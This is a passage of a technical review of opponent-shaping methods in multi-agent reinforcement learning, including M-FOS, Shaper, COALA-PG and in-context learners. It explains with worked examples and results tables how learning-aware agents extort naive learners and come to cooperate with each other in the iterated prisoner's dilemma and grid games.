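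Most of the gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are small compared with the error margins. The clearest improvement came in Avalon, when the agent used a separate estimate of what each observer could see. Its win rate then rose to 0.557 ± 0.048 looking one update ahead and 0.507 ± 0.012 looking three ahead. Sane and colleagues argue that planning several updates ahead is essential in this game, but their best result came from looking only one ahead.

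They did not compare their method with LOLA, which they thought required too much computation to run in these games. They also measured the shaping agent's own success, which is weak evidence of whether belief shaping would lead agents to reciprocate in a social dilemma. Every agent played only against co-players that had trained alongside it, so it may have learned to influence only those observers.

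## M-FOS and Shaper: treating a co-player's whole learning process as a game

A LOLA agent usually looks only one learning step ahead. But a co-player may learn for hundreds of steps, and early generosity can increase the agent's reward much later. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers developed several methods that train an agent on its total reward over a long stretch of a co-player's learning.

### Learning a good starting policy

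*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which extends model-agnostic meta-learning to settings where co-players also learn. Both agents follow ordinary policy gradients for several updates, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-learning agent's starting policy to increase its total reward over those updates.

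The starting policy affects this total by determining how the agent plays the first games, what the agent learns from them, and what the co-player learns from them. Meta-MAPG's gradient has a term for each of these three effects. An older method, Meta-PG, has no term for the effect on the co-player's learning, which LOLA's shaping term captures.

Ignoring it can make training counterproductive. Kim and colleagues used a simple game in which agent 1 picks a number x and receives xy, while agent 2 picks y and receives −xy. After one gradient step of size α, the numbers are x + αy and y − αx. Suppose y starts at 1 and α is 0.5. Agent 1's payoff after the step is then (x + 0.5)(1 − 0.5x), which is highest, at about 0.78, when x starts at 0.75. Meta-PG treats agent 2's new number, 1 − 0.5x, as given, so it keeps raising x as long as that number is positive. It stops at x = 2, where the payoff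 is 0. Without meta-training, an agent starting at x = 0 would have received 0.5.

In the IPD, Kim and colleagues trained agents on a population of naive learners with different starting policies, some mostly cooperative and some mostly defecting. Agents trained with the older methods defected from the start, and their co-players soon did the same. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated in the first games and then took advantage of the co-player's growing willingness to cooperate. With new co-players from the same population, it earned a total reward of 13.8, compared with 6.1 for Meta-PG. With co-players from a clearly different population, it earned 11.1, compared with 7.6 for Meta-PG. Meta-MAPG therefore still did better when the starting policies were unfamiliar, although all these co-players learned by policy gradients.

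Meta-MAPG sets only the agent's starting policy. After that, the agent learns naively and can't change its plan if the co-player reacts unexpectedly. The method also has to differentiate through every update, and in the IPD it could handle only about seven updates.

### The meta-game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both limits. Their method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's course of learning as a game in its own right, which they call the meta-game:

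| | Ordinary repeated game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | The result of the previous round | All players' current policies |
| **Action** | One move | The agent's policy for the next game |
| **Reward** | The payoff from one round | The agent's return from one full game |
| **Episode** | One game of many rounds | Many games, with the co-player learning after each |

In the IPD, a memory-one policy consists of five probabilities, so the state of the meta-game is ten numbers. A small neural network, the meta-policy, reads these ten numbers and outputs the five that make up the agent's next policy. One episode of the meta-game against a naive learner goes like this:

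1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play a game. Lu and colleagues calculated the expected discounted rewards exactly instead of simulating the rounds.
3. The naive learner takes one gradient step to improve its own reward. Meanwhile, the meta-policy reads the two policies that have just played and chooses the agent's next one.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have played 100 games.
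5. The outer loop adjusts the meta-policy's weights to increase the agent's total reward over the 100 games. The next episode begins with a new co-player.

M-FOS learns by trial and error how its policy affects the co-player's learning, whereas LOLA uses second derivatives. If a generous policy in game 10 makes the co-player more cooperative, the agent's rewards rise from game 11 onwards, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes generosity more likely in similar situations. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that needs only first derivatives. They also trained it separately with a genetic algorithm, which needs no derivatives because it makes random changes to the weights and keeps the versions that score best.

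But trial and error takes a lot of experience. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified M-FOS that divides the possible policies into a finite grid. They proved an upper bound on the experience it needs, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of situations and actions in the underlying game. Even in the IPD, rounding each of the ten probabilities to the nearest tenth leaves 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, states. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which can generalise between similar policies and so don't have to visit them all.

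### Exploiting other learners

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of co-player. They used the same IPD payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, so mutual cooperation earns −1 per round and mutual defection −2. M-MAML is their own variant of Meta-MAPG, which uses exact gradients to look across all 100 updates. In each cell below, M-FOS's average reward comes first:

| Co-player | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
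|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

LOLA earned only −1.30 against a naive learner, even though it had a perfect model of how that learner would update. M-FOS did much better by planning further ahead. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become fairly cooperative, then alternated between defection and an extortionate policy that kept the learner cooperating. This works because the learner changes its policy only a little after each game, so it keeps cooperating for a while after M-FOS starts defecting. The learner ended up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A fixed extortionate policy can't push a co-player below that level.

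To test M-FOS without this time lag, the researchers showed the co-player M-FOS's next policy and let it take a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS then settled on a strategy close to the extortion that Press and Dyson had described, and earned −0.71. That score would correspond to an extortion factor of about 3 if the co-player cooperated in every round.

M-FOS's result against LOLA depends on the training algorithm. With PPO, the two agents came close to mutual cooperation. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS exploited LOLA and scored −0.73. The paper's main table gives only this better score, which suggests that M-FOS exploits LOLA regardless of how it is trained. Foerster and colleagues had left open whether an adversary with a wider search could exploit LOLA, and the genetic algorithm result shows that it can.

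Players cannot gain from cooperating in matching pennies, so the game measures only exploitation. M-FOS won an average of 0.20 per round from a naive learner, while LOLA won 0.02. LOLA drifted towards random play, which is safe but wins nothing on average, whereas M-FOS kept moving the learner from one exploitable policy to the next.

M-FOS did worse in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. After a single update, LOLA had usually committed to driving straight, so M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to swerve. M-FOS scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −86 because neither swerved.

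### From naive partners to other shapers

M-FOS agents can also train against each other, which Lu and colleagues call meta-self-play. Neither agent needs a model of how the other learns, which avoids the infinite regress of agents modelling agents that model them. But both agents are naive learners at the meta level, and the meta-policies they learn depend heavily on their initial ones.

Lu and colleagues addressed this with a training schedule. An M-FOS agent meets a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise. Training starts with λ at 1, so the agent first learns to shape naive learners. The researchers then lower λ to 0, slowly enough for the agent to stay close to its best play against the current mix of co-players. They adapted the idea from game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's procedure for choosing among equilibria. In that procedure, all players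 start from a shared expectation of how a rational player would behave.

In the IPD, M-FOS agents trained this way earned −1.01 against each other, and most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat. Each agent was rewarded only for its own score. But the schedule matters, because it gives both agents the same starting point, which Lu and colleagues chose.

In Coin Game, M-FOS could not read its co-player's policy. It used a recurrent network to process the games played so far and produce a short list of numbers, which a second recurrent network took into account when choosing moves in the next game. The totals were as follows:

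| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 | 20.56 | 41.12 |
| Two naive learners | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |

The naive learner gradually picked up more coins of its own colour, as a cooperative player would, but it lost heavily because M-FOS didn't do the same. An M-FOS agent earned more than twice as much by exploiting a naive learner as by cooperating with another M-FOS agent.

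### One network with a longer memory

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) developed the agent in *The Good Shepherd* independently of M-FOS. It plays one fixed policy while its co-players learn, and the outer loop adjusts this policy according to the agent's total reward over the co-players' whole course of learning. The agent matched the best simple alternative, such as tit-for-tat, in eleven of twelve two-player games and clearly did better in the twelfth, the prisoner's dilemma. But a fixed policy can't respond when a co-player learns faster than expected or stops learning.

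Shaper, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), can respond in this way and is simpler than M-FOS. Khan and colleagues distinguish between history and context, both of which a shaping agent may need to remember. History is what has happened in the current game, which the agent needs to reciprocate. Context is what has happened over all the games with this co-player, which shows how the co-player is learning. The Coin Game version of M-FOS uses separate networks for the two. Like RL², Shaper trains a single recurrent network, which chooses every move itself and clears its memory only when a new co-player arrives.

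Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies. This method creates many copies of the network with slightly different weights, has each copy play a full series of games, and moves the weights towards those of the copies that scored best. It uses only the total score of each series, so it doesn't have to work out which of thousands of moves affected that score. In the largest environment, M-FOS earned about twice as much reward when trained with evolution strategies as it did with PPO.

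A co-player usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of Shaper's memory follows only one game. The researchers therefore averaged the memories across the batch. This made no significant difference to Shaper, but it helped M-FOS learn faster in the IPD. Meulemans and colleagues later found that M-FOS's treatment of such batches biases its gradient estimates.

### Tests in larger environments

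Khan and colleagues tested these methods in matrix games of 100 rounds, in Coin Game, and in a larger world called IPD in the Matrix. In this world, two agents with a limited field of view move around an eight-by-eight grid and collect coins marked "cooperate" or "defect". When one agent hits the other with a beam, they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's coins determine its probability of cooperating. An agent with one "cooperate" coin and three "defect" coins cooperates with probability 1/4.

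The table shows average rewards against naive learners, with the shaping agent's reward first. The figures are per round in the two matrix games and per game in the other two environments:

| Method | IPD | Matching pennies | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
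| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In the IPD, Shaper came close to the maximum payoff of 0, which an agent gets only by defecting against a co-player that always cooperates. In matching pennies, the Good Shepherd won nothing, because a learner can find the best reply to any fixed policy that isn't random.

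The Good Shepherd did best in Coin Game although it has no memory, which led Khan and colleagues to question whether the game was a good test. They found that an agent can often tell from the current positions what has just happened. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, for example, one of them has probably just taken a coin that wasn't its own. They also found that a practised agent could collect the coins so quickly that a new co-player never learned to play. A high score might therefore come from depriving the co-player of experience instead of shaping what it learned. To prevent this, they showed each agent the grid centred on itself, which allowed new agents to learn even against practised ones.

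In IPD in the Matrix, shaping benefited both sides. Shaper started by collecting almost all the coins, particularly the "defect" ones. This left the co-player with mostly "cooperate" coins, so it earned rewards while playing cooperatively and learned to keep doing so. In the end, about 40 per cent of Shaper's coins and 60 per cent of the co-player's were "cooperate" coins, compared with about 10 per cent for pairs of naive learners. Shaper therefore produced cooperation partly by controlling which coins were available, which an agent can't do in the ordinary IPD.

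Two further experiments tested what Shaper's memory contributes. In the first, an IPD co-player stopped learning after two games, so the best strategy from then on was to stop shaping it and exploit its fixed policy. Shaper adapted to the change and averaged −0.8, while a version without context averaged −1.25. In the second, the researchers cleared Shaper's memory after every game of matching pennies. This reduced its winnings from 0.5 per round to 0 when games lasted two rounds, but they stayed at 0.5 when games lasted 100 rounds, because a single game was then long enough to infer the co-player's current policy.

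Khan and colleagues also had the agents, which had trained only with naive learners, play each other in IPD in the Matrix without further training. Two Shaper agents earned about 16.5 each, and two M-FOS agents did almost as well. But when Shaper met M-FOS, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1, roughly what naive learners earn together. Two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing. An agent's success with naive learners, or with copies of itself, is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do with another kind of shaper.

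### Does this count as learned cooperation?

M-FOS and Shaper reward an agent only for its own total score, so whether it learns to cooperate depends on what its partners will tolerate. Fung and colleagues state that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners and becomes reciprocal through meta-self-play. A 2026 retest in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* confirmed this difference in the IPD. M-FOS and Shaper agents trained on naive learners scored poorly against copies of themselves, while M-FOS agents trained in meta-self-play cooperated almost fully.

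Language models show the same pattern. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to a small model, Gemma 2 2B, giving it a written count of past outcomes in place of Shaper's internal memory. In an IPD where mutual defection pays 1 point, the shaping model learned to exploit its naive co-player, earning 3.96 points per round to the co-player's 0.10. It used its influence to establish cooperation only after the researchers changed its payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome.

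They also need a lot of practice. For the IPD, Khan and colleagues ran Shaper for 5,000 generations of 1,000 candidate networks, and each candidate played co-players through 100 games of learning. This is possible in a simulation because researchers can restart a co-player from scratch as often as necessary, which they can't do with a rival firm or a group of people.

An agent could instead practise on simulated learners before it meets real ones. Balaguer and colleagues tried this in a game where four people each decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and the agent divides it among them. If the agent splits it equally, each person gets back only 0.4 units for every unit they contribute, so they earn most by contributing nothing. The agent can change this by giving more to those who contribute. After training on simulated participants, it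 raised the welfare of human groups more than several standard ways of dividing the fund did. The experiment involved 236 groups, but the researchers discarded 39 per cent of the responses because random moves had replaced those of people who dropped out. The agent was rewarded for the participants' average welfare, so it had no reason to exploit them.

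## COALA-PG: why agents that exploit learners cooperate with each other

Meulemans and colleagues used the IPD to explain why agents that first learn to exploit naive learners, as M-FOS agents do before meta-self-play, can end up cooperating with each other. They tested the explanation with a training method called co-agent learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG).

Like Shaper, COALA-PG trains a single network with a long memory to maximise its total reward over a co-player's whole course of learning, but it uses a policy gradient instead of evolution strategies. The difficulty is deciding how much credit each action should get.

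### Crediting an action for its effect on the co-player

A naive learner usually updates its policy after a batch of games, because a single game is too noisy to learn from. Meulemans and colleagues therefore had the learning-aware agent play B parallel series of games against the same co-player. In their IPD experiments, B was 16 and each series had 20 games of 10 rounds. After each set of 16 parallel games, the co-player updated its policy once, using all of them. An action in one series could therefore change the co-player's behaviour in every series, but only from the next game onwards.

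The agent's network runs separately in each series, and its memory covers only that series. The same agent can therefore play a single series against another learning-aware agent, where there is no batch.

Write J for the agent's expected total reward, averaged over the series. Meulemans and colleagues proved that its gradient is

∇J = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) · ( Nᵢₜ/B + Σⱼ Fⱼₜ/B ) ]

Here i and j number the series, t numbers the steps, and hᵢₜ is everything the agent has observed in series i since it met this co-player. Nᵢₜ is the reward the agent collects in the rest of the current game of series i, and Fⱼₜ is the reward it collects in series j from the next game onwards.

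The proof starts from the ordinary policy gradient for J, which credits each action with all later rewards in every series. But an action can't affect the other games in progress until the co-player's next update. Rewards from those games before the update contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so the formula leaves them out.

An ordinary policy gradient applied to each series separately would look different in three ways:

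- It would credit an action only with later rewards in its own series. COALA-PG averages later rewards over all B series, because the co-player's update affects them all.
- It would average the gradient terms over the series, while COALA-PG adds them up. One action has only about 1/B of the influence on the co-player's update, so averaging would make the learning signal for shaping vanish in large batches.
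- It would count the rest of the current game in full. COALA-PG divides that reward by B, which keeps an action's immediate and later effects in the right proportion.

Suppose B is 4 and each series has one game left after the current one. In one of the four current games, the agent cooperates where defecting would have earned it 1 point more. The co-player learns from all four games and becomes slightly more cooperative, which earns the agent an extra 0.5 points in each of the four remaining games. The agent gives up 1 point and gains 2, so it should make this move more often.

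The researchers compared COALA-PG with two other rules. Their batch-unaware rule is the ordinary policy gradient just described. The M-FOS rule averages later rewards over the batch and adds up the terms, as COALA-PG does, but counts the current game in full. In the example, the three rules credit the move as follows:

| Rule | Current game | Later games | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −1/4 | (4 × 0.5)/4 = 0.5 | +0.25 |
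| M-FOS | −1 | (4 × 0.5)/4 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Batch-unaware | −1/4 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | −0.125 |

Only COALA-PG makes the move more likely. The other two totals differ by a factor of B but have the same sign, which may be why those two rules performed identically against naive learners in the IPD. The error grows with batch size. If B is 16 and the later gain still totals 2 points, M-FOS credits the move with −1 + 2/16, or −0.875.

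Meulemans and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient during IPD training. With COALA-PG, the part from later games and the part from the current game were balanced. With the other two rules, the part from later games was far too small, so the agents learned mainly from immediate rewards. Lu and colleagues had avoided this problem in their IPD experiments by calculating expected rewards exactly, without sampled batches.

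### From extortion to cooperation

To explain why learning awareness leads to cooperation, the researchers returned to memory-one policies, for which they could calculate every gradient exactly. They used the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues with 2 points added to each, so a player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the co-player's by 2. The naive learners took ordinary gradient steps, and the learning-aware agents differentiated their total reward through all these steps. Each experiment used 32 random seeds.

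The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started as unconditional defectors. In a separate check with 64 seeds, Press and Dyson's formula for extortionate policies fitted the learned policies well but random policies badly.

A simplified case shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose that an agent cooperates with probability r if its co-player has just cooperated, and otherwise defects. For the co-player, one more cooperative move costs 1 point and brings a reply worth 2 points with probability r. If future rewards count almost fully, the gain is 2r − 1, so a naive learner moves towards cooperation only if r is above 1/2. Once it always cooperates, the agent averages 2 − r per round and the learner 2r − 1:

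| r | Learner's gain from one more cooperative move | Agent's average in the end | Learner's average in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 (the learner defects) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any r between 1/2 and 1, this is one of Press and Dyson's extortionate policies. At r = 0.75, the extortion factor χ is 2.5. An agent that will face the learner for a long time does best with r somewhat above 1/2. A higher r makes the learner cooperate sooner, because the learner gains more from cooperating, but it leaves the agent with less once the learner cooperates.

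The researchers then took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other. Their policies became cooperative because the agents no longer saw their opponents learn during a series of games. A learning-aware agent changes its weights only after a whole series has ended, so each agent faces what looks like a fixed policy, and the best reply to a fixed extortionate policy is to cooperate.

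In the simplified case, suppose both agents have r = 0.75. One more cooperative move then gains either agent about 0.5 points from the other's immediate reply, and later replies increase this gain. Both agents therefore raise r, which makes cooperation more rewarding for the other agent, until both play tit-for-tat. An agent extorts its co-player by making cooperation rewarding for it, so when both agents do this, both have a reason to cooperate.

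The argument fails if the agents never learn to extort. Two agents that start at r = 1/2 with γ = 0.96 each lose 0.04 points by cooperating once more, since 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.04. Both lower r, which makes cooperation even less profitable, and they end up defecting. In the full experiment, groups of only learning-aware agents also failed to escape mutual defection. No one learned during their games, so they could not discover that reciprocity can change a co-player's policy, and they were in effect slower naive learners.

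Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with naive learners did cooperate. A learning-aware agent in such a group follows the sum of two gradients. Games with naive learners move it from defection towards extortion, and games with other learning-aware agents move it from extortion towards cooperation. Lu and colleagues applied the same two influences in sequence when training M-FOS, starting with naive learners and ending with self-play. Their schedule suggests that agents need naive partners to leave mutual defection but don't need them afterwards.

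Mutual defection is normally an equilibrium of the IPD, but not in a mixed group that includes naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues found that for an agent that always defects, following the gradient raises only one of the five probabilities, the one for cooperating after the agent has defected and the co-player has cooperated. Raising it rewards naive learners for cooperating.

Agents that started out defecting almost unconditionally soon learned to shape naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other. Shaping naive learners gave them no reason to cooperate in the opening round. Playing other learning-aware agents that had begun to reciprocate gave them that reason, and cooperation then rose abruptly.

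Strict tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium of the mixed group either, because an agent can make naive learners cooperate faster by departing from it slightly. Agents that started with tit-for-tat made that change, and their final policies still cooperated fully with each other.

### LOLA's look-ahead revisited

LOLA agents learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the group. This is consistent with this account because each LOLA agent shapes a simulated naive learner, which starts with the real co-player's parameters and takes one or more learning steps.

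After one or two steps, the simulated learner is still close to the real co-player. The LOLA agent therefore has an incentive to shape a learner, and also to cooperate with an extortioner, because the real co-player is trying to extort too. After many steps, the simulated learner no longer resembles the co-player. It may have become a nearly unconditional cooperator, against which an agent loses nothing by reciprocating less. Each LOLA agent is then preparing to exploit a compliant learner, but it faces another agent doing the same.

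Meulemans and colleagues tested this with exact gradients and 64 seeds, using the DiCE version of LOLA. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they used few look-ahead steps but earned little when they used many. To find out whether the low-earning agents always defected, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which showed that the policy was extortionate. The low scores therefore came from two agents trying to extort each other.

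If what is missing is an incentive to cooperate with the co-player as it currently is, restoring it should help. The researchers mixed LOLA's update with the ordinary gradient, calculated at the co-player's real parameters, and this improved the results of agents that looked many steps ahead. The ordinary gradient got no weight for agents looking one or two steps ahead, 0.25 for three, 0.4 for ten and 0.6 for twenty. This supports the diagnosis, but users of the method would still have to find a suitable weight for each setting.

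Willi and colleagues found that LOLA also fails when its assumed learning step is very small. Looking further ahead strengthens shaping but can remove the incentive to be fair. LOLA therefore works only in a middle range of settings, and its formula doesn't specify that range.

COALA-PG's gradient is almost the same as LOLA's if the agent remembers only the current game and its naive partners start with the parameters of the other learning-aware agents. The differences are that COALA-PG counts rewards over the whole course of learning and allows for randomness in the co-player's updates. COALA-PG also estimates the co-player's response from sampled games, so it needs no second derivatives. LOLA's derivatives give more detailed information if the model of the co-player is accurate, but can be misleading if it isn't.

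### Networks with memory in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

A memory-one agent can't remember enough to tell its co-players apart, so it must treat them all alike. Meulemans and colleagues next trained agents with a recurrent network called Hawk, whose computation grows only linearly with the length of the history it processes. These agents remembered every round since they had met their co-player. Naive learners had the same kind of network but could remember only the current game. An agent's input didn't identify its co-player, so the agent had to infer what kind of co-player it faced from how the co-player played.

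For a fair comparison, the researchers trained this same network with each of COALA-PG, M-FOS and the batch-unaware rule. For M-FOS, they used its update rule, which they reconstructed from published code, without its original two-network design. They tuned each method's settings separately on three random seeds, then ran the final experiments on five new ones.

When their partners were all naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than agents trained by the other two rules. They defected little in the early games, while the learner was becoming cooperative, and exploited it towards the end of the series. M-FOS agents defected from the start, so they had less cooperation to exploit later. This matches the worked example, in which the M-FOS rule includes the immediate loss from cooperating but very little of the later gain.

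The researchers then trained groups of four learning-aware agents, which met naive learners three quarters of the time and each other the rest. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while still extorting the naive learners. Groups trained by the M-FOS rule or the batch-unaware rule ended in mutual defection. COALA-PG agents also ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the naive learners, as the exact-gradient analysis predicts. LOLA agents with the same kind of network behaved as they had in the exact-gradient experiments.

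COALA-PG agents could also lead M-FOS agents to cooperate. In another experiment, agents of each kind trained with agents of the other kind and with naive learners. When the two kinds met, COALA-PG agents averaged 0.850 ± 0.037 points per round and M-FOS agents 0.853 ± 0.017, close to the 1 point for full cooperation. M-FOS agents can therefore learn to cooperate if a partner gives them an incentive. But the two kinds had trained together, so the result doesn't show how COALA-PG agents would treat an unfamiliar co-player.

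The researchers did not pair COALA-PG agents with LOLA agents, but they expected COALA-PG agents to extort them as they extort naive learners. A LOLA agent updates its policy as often as a naive learner does, so a COALA-PG agent could practise repeatedly on its whole course of learning, while the LOLA agent would never see the COALA-PG agent learn.

### CleanUp-lite

To test COALA-PG in a sequential social dilemma, the researchers built CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a five-by-four grid. One outer column is a river and the opposite one is an orchard. An agent cleans a polluted river square by moving onto it and earns 1 point by moving onto an apple.

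At each step, a new patch of pollution appears with probability 0.35 if there is room in the river. If P squares are polluted, a new apple grows with probability 1 − P/3, and no apples grow once P reaches 3. Each game starts with three polluted squares and no apples, so neither agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. Either agent can also zap the other from up to two squares away. A zap succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and an agent that is hit cannot move, harvest or clean for five steps.

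In the first experiment, learning-aware agents trained only with naive learners, over series of 100 games, each 64 steps long. COALA-PG agents again earned more than agents trained by the other two rules. Their co-players learned to zap them less often, which left both sides more time to work. The naive learners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents, but the gap was smaller than with the other rules. The river stayed cleaner and more apples grew.

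The naive learners also earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by the other rules, even though the cleaning was divided unequally. To exploit a naive learner in this game, an agent has to let it clean the river, and a cleaner river produces apples that both agents can collect. But the agents trained by the other rules were also trying to exploit the naive learners, so the comparison doesn't show that the learners did as well as they would have with a fair partner.

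In the second experiment, three learning-aware agents trained with each other and with naive learners, whom they again met three quarters of the time. COALA-PG agents earned more when playing each other than M-FOS or batch-unaware agents did. They zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly, and their zapping decreased during training. Zapping was also rarer than in the experiment with naive learners alone, which suggests that the learning-aware agents had discouraged each other from zapping.

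In the second experiment, each naive learner started as a copy of a current learning-aware agent and learned for only five games, because learning CleanUp-lite from scratch would have taken too many. LOLA similarly starts its simulated learner with the co-player's parameters. A mixed group therefore doesn't need a separate supply of unskilled agents, as long as some of its members update quickly enough for others to see the effects of their own behaviour.

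### How well the results hold up

Meulemans and colleagues have not released code for COALA-PG. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports an independent reconstruction that reproduced only half of the IPD results. When trained on naive learners alone, it earned 1.376 and 1.401 in two runs, above the pass mark of 0.40 that the researchers had set in advance, and it learned faster than the original. When trained in a mixed group, it failed to reproduce the cooperation between learning-aware agents, scoring 0.035 where a pass required at least 0.5.

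The reconstruction took fewer optimisation steps per training iteration than the original settings specify. A further run with the original number also failed, so that difference doesn't explain the result. The failure might still come from another error in the reconstruction, or it might mean that mixed training works only under narrow conditions. The exact-gradient experiments don't depend on these details and remain the best evidence for the explanation. The evidence that large networks can learn to cooperate in the same way is weaker.

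In the researchers' IPD tournament, which used the standard payoffs, the reconstruction trained on naive learners came last of nine methods, with 1.54 points per round. Agents that have learned only to extort can be expected to do badly with each other, but this one did little better against the tournament's naive learner, earning 2.02 points to the learner's 1.93, while M-FOS earned 3.88 to the learner's 1.08. The reconstruction had apparently learned to shape one kind of learner under one set of conditions. The tournament's games were twice as long as those it had trained on, and the naive learner there took large steps with exact gradients.

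All of Meulemans and colleagues' experiments use two-player games, where an agent can reward or punish its co-player by changing how it plays. In a larger group, withholding cooperation to punish one player also hurts those who cooperate. The explanation of how extortion leads to cooperation would need a further step to cover such groups, and these experiments don't test one.

The need for naive partners is also a problem because, in a mixed group, learning-aware agents cooperate with those that can extort them in return and exploit those that can't. Their reward gives them no incentive to treat naive learners fairly. If the naive learners represent people or firms that adapt to short-term results, the average reward among learning-aware agents would be a poor measure of how well the whole group does.

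Weis and colleagues, including Meulemans, criticise this strict division into fast naive learners and slow learning-aware agents. Their own agents learn to cooperate without it.

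## Inferring a co-player's strategy within one episode

Weis and colleagues trained agents that use in-context learning to adapt to each co-player within a single game. Other agents can learn to shape this adaptation as they would shape a naive learner's weight updates, so the group needs no separate naive learners.

### Partners without labels

The game is an IPD of 100 rounds with the payoffs from the COALA-PG analysis, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the co-player 2. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy. The researchers draw that strategy's five probabilities of cooperating at random between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which kind of co-player it faces. Its only input is the history of the current game, which it processes with a small recurrent network.

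To play well against a random strategy, an agent has to find out how the strategy responds. Suppose the co-player looks only at the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Cooperating once more loses the agent one point now and gains it an average of 2(p − q) points in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if p − q is above 1/2. When p and q are random, this holds for one co-player in eight. Defection is the best reply to most of these co-players, so agents don't learn to cooperate by copying them.

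An ideal learner would estimate p and q as the game went on. If it started by treating all values as equally likely, then after k cooperative replies in n attempts it would estimate the probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Say the co-player cooperated after 7 of the agent's 8 cooperative moves and after 1 of its 6 defections. The estimates are 0.8 and 0.25, which differ by 0.55, so the agent should cooperate. Weis and colleagues left this formula out of their agents and expected training to produce something that works like it, because an agent that adapts well earns more across the range of partners. They call the result an in-context best response.

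An agent that adapts like this can be extorted. To get it to cooperate, a co-player only has to keep p − q above 1/2, for instance with p = 0.75 and q = 0, and can exploit it the rest of the time. The same threshold applied to the naive learner in the simplified COALA-PG case, but an in-context learner responds within one game.

Each learning agent therefore learns at two speeds. It adapts quickly during a game, which lets its co-player shape its behavior. Its weights change slowly between games, and these changes reflect how its co-players adapted, so it can also learn to shape their behavior.

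### Two training methods

Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. The network chooses moves and also estimates V(x), the future reward it can expect after history x. After each move, the algorithm compares the outcome with this estimate:

A = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

Like other policy-gradient methods, A2C makes moves with a positive advantage A more likely. Each A2C agent is a naive learner. The main differences from the naive learners that ended up defecting against each other are its long memory and wide range of partners.

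The other method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is new. It uses a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Here the items are the agent's observations, rewards and own actions. The model can therefore simulate the rest of a game, including what the agent itself will do. Training goes like this:

1. The model learns from 200,000 games between pairs of random memory-one strategies.
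2. Before each move, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds many times, and averages the rewards that follow each possible action. This gives an estimated value Q for cooperating and another for defecting.
3. The agent chooses action a after history x with a probability proportional to p(a | x) · exp(βQ(x, a)), where p is the model's own prediction of what the agent will do.
4. After 20,000 games, a new model learns from all the games collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2. The researchers ran 30 such phases.

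Suppose the model predicts that the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Q is 2 points higher for cooperation. With β = 1, the odds of cooperating become e² to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The next model learns to predict this more cooperative behaviour, and the agent can then improve on it again.

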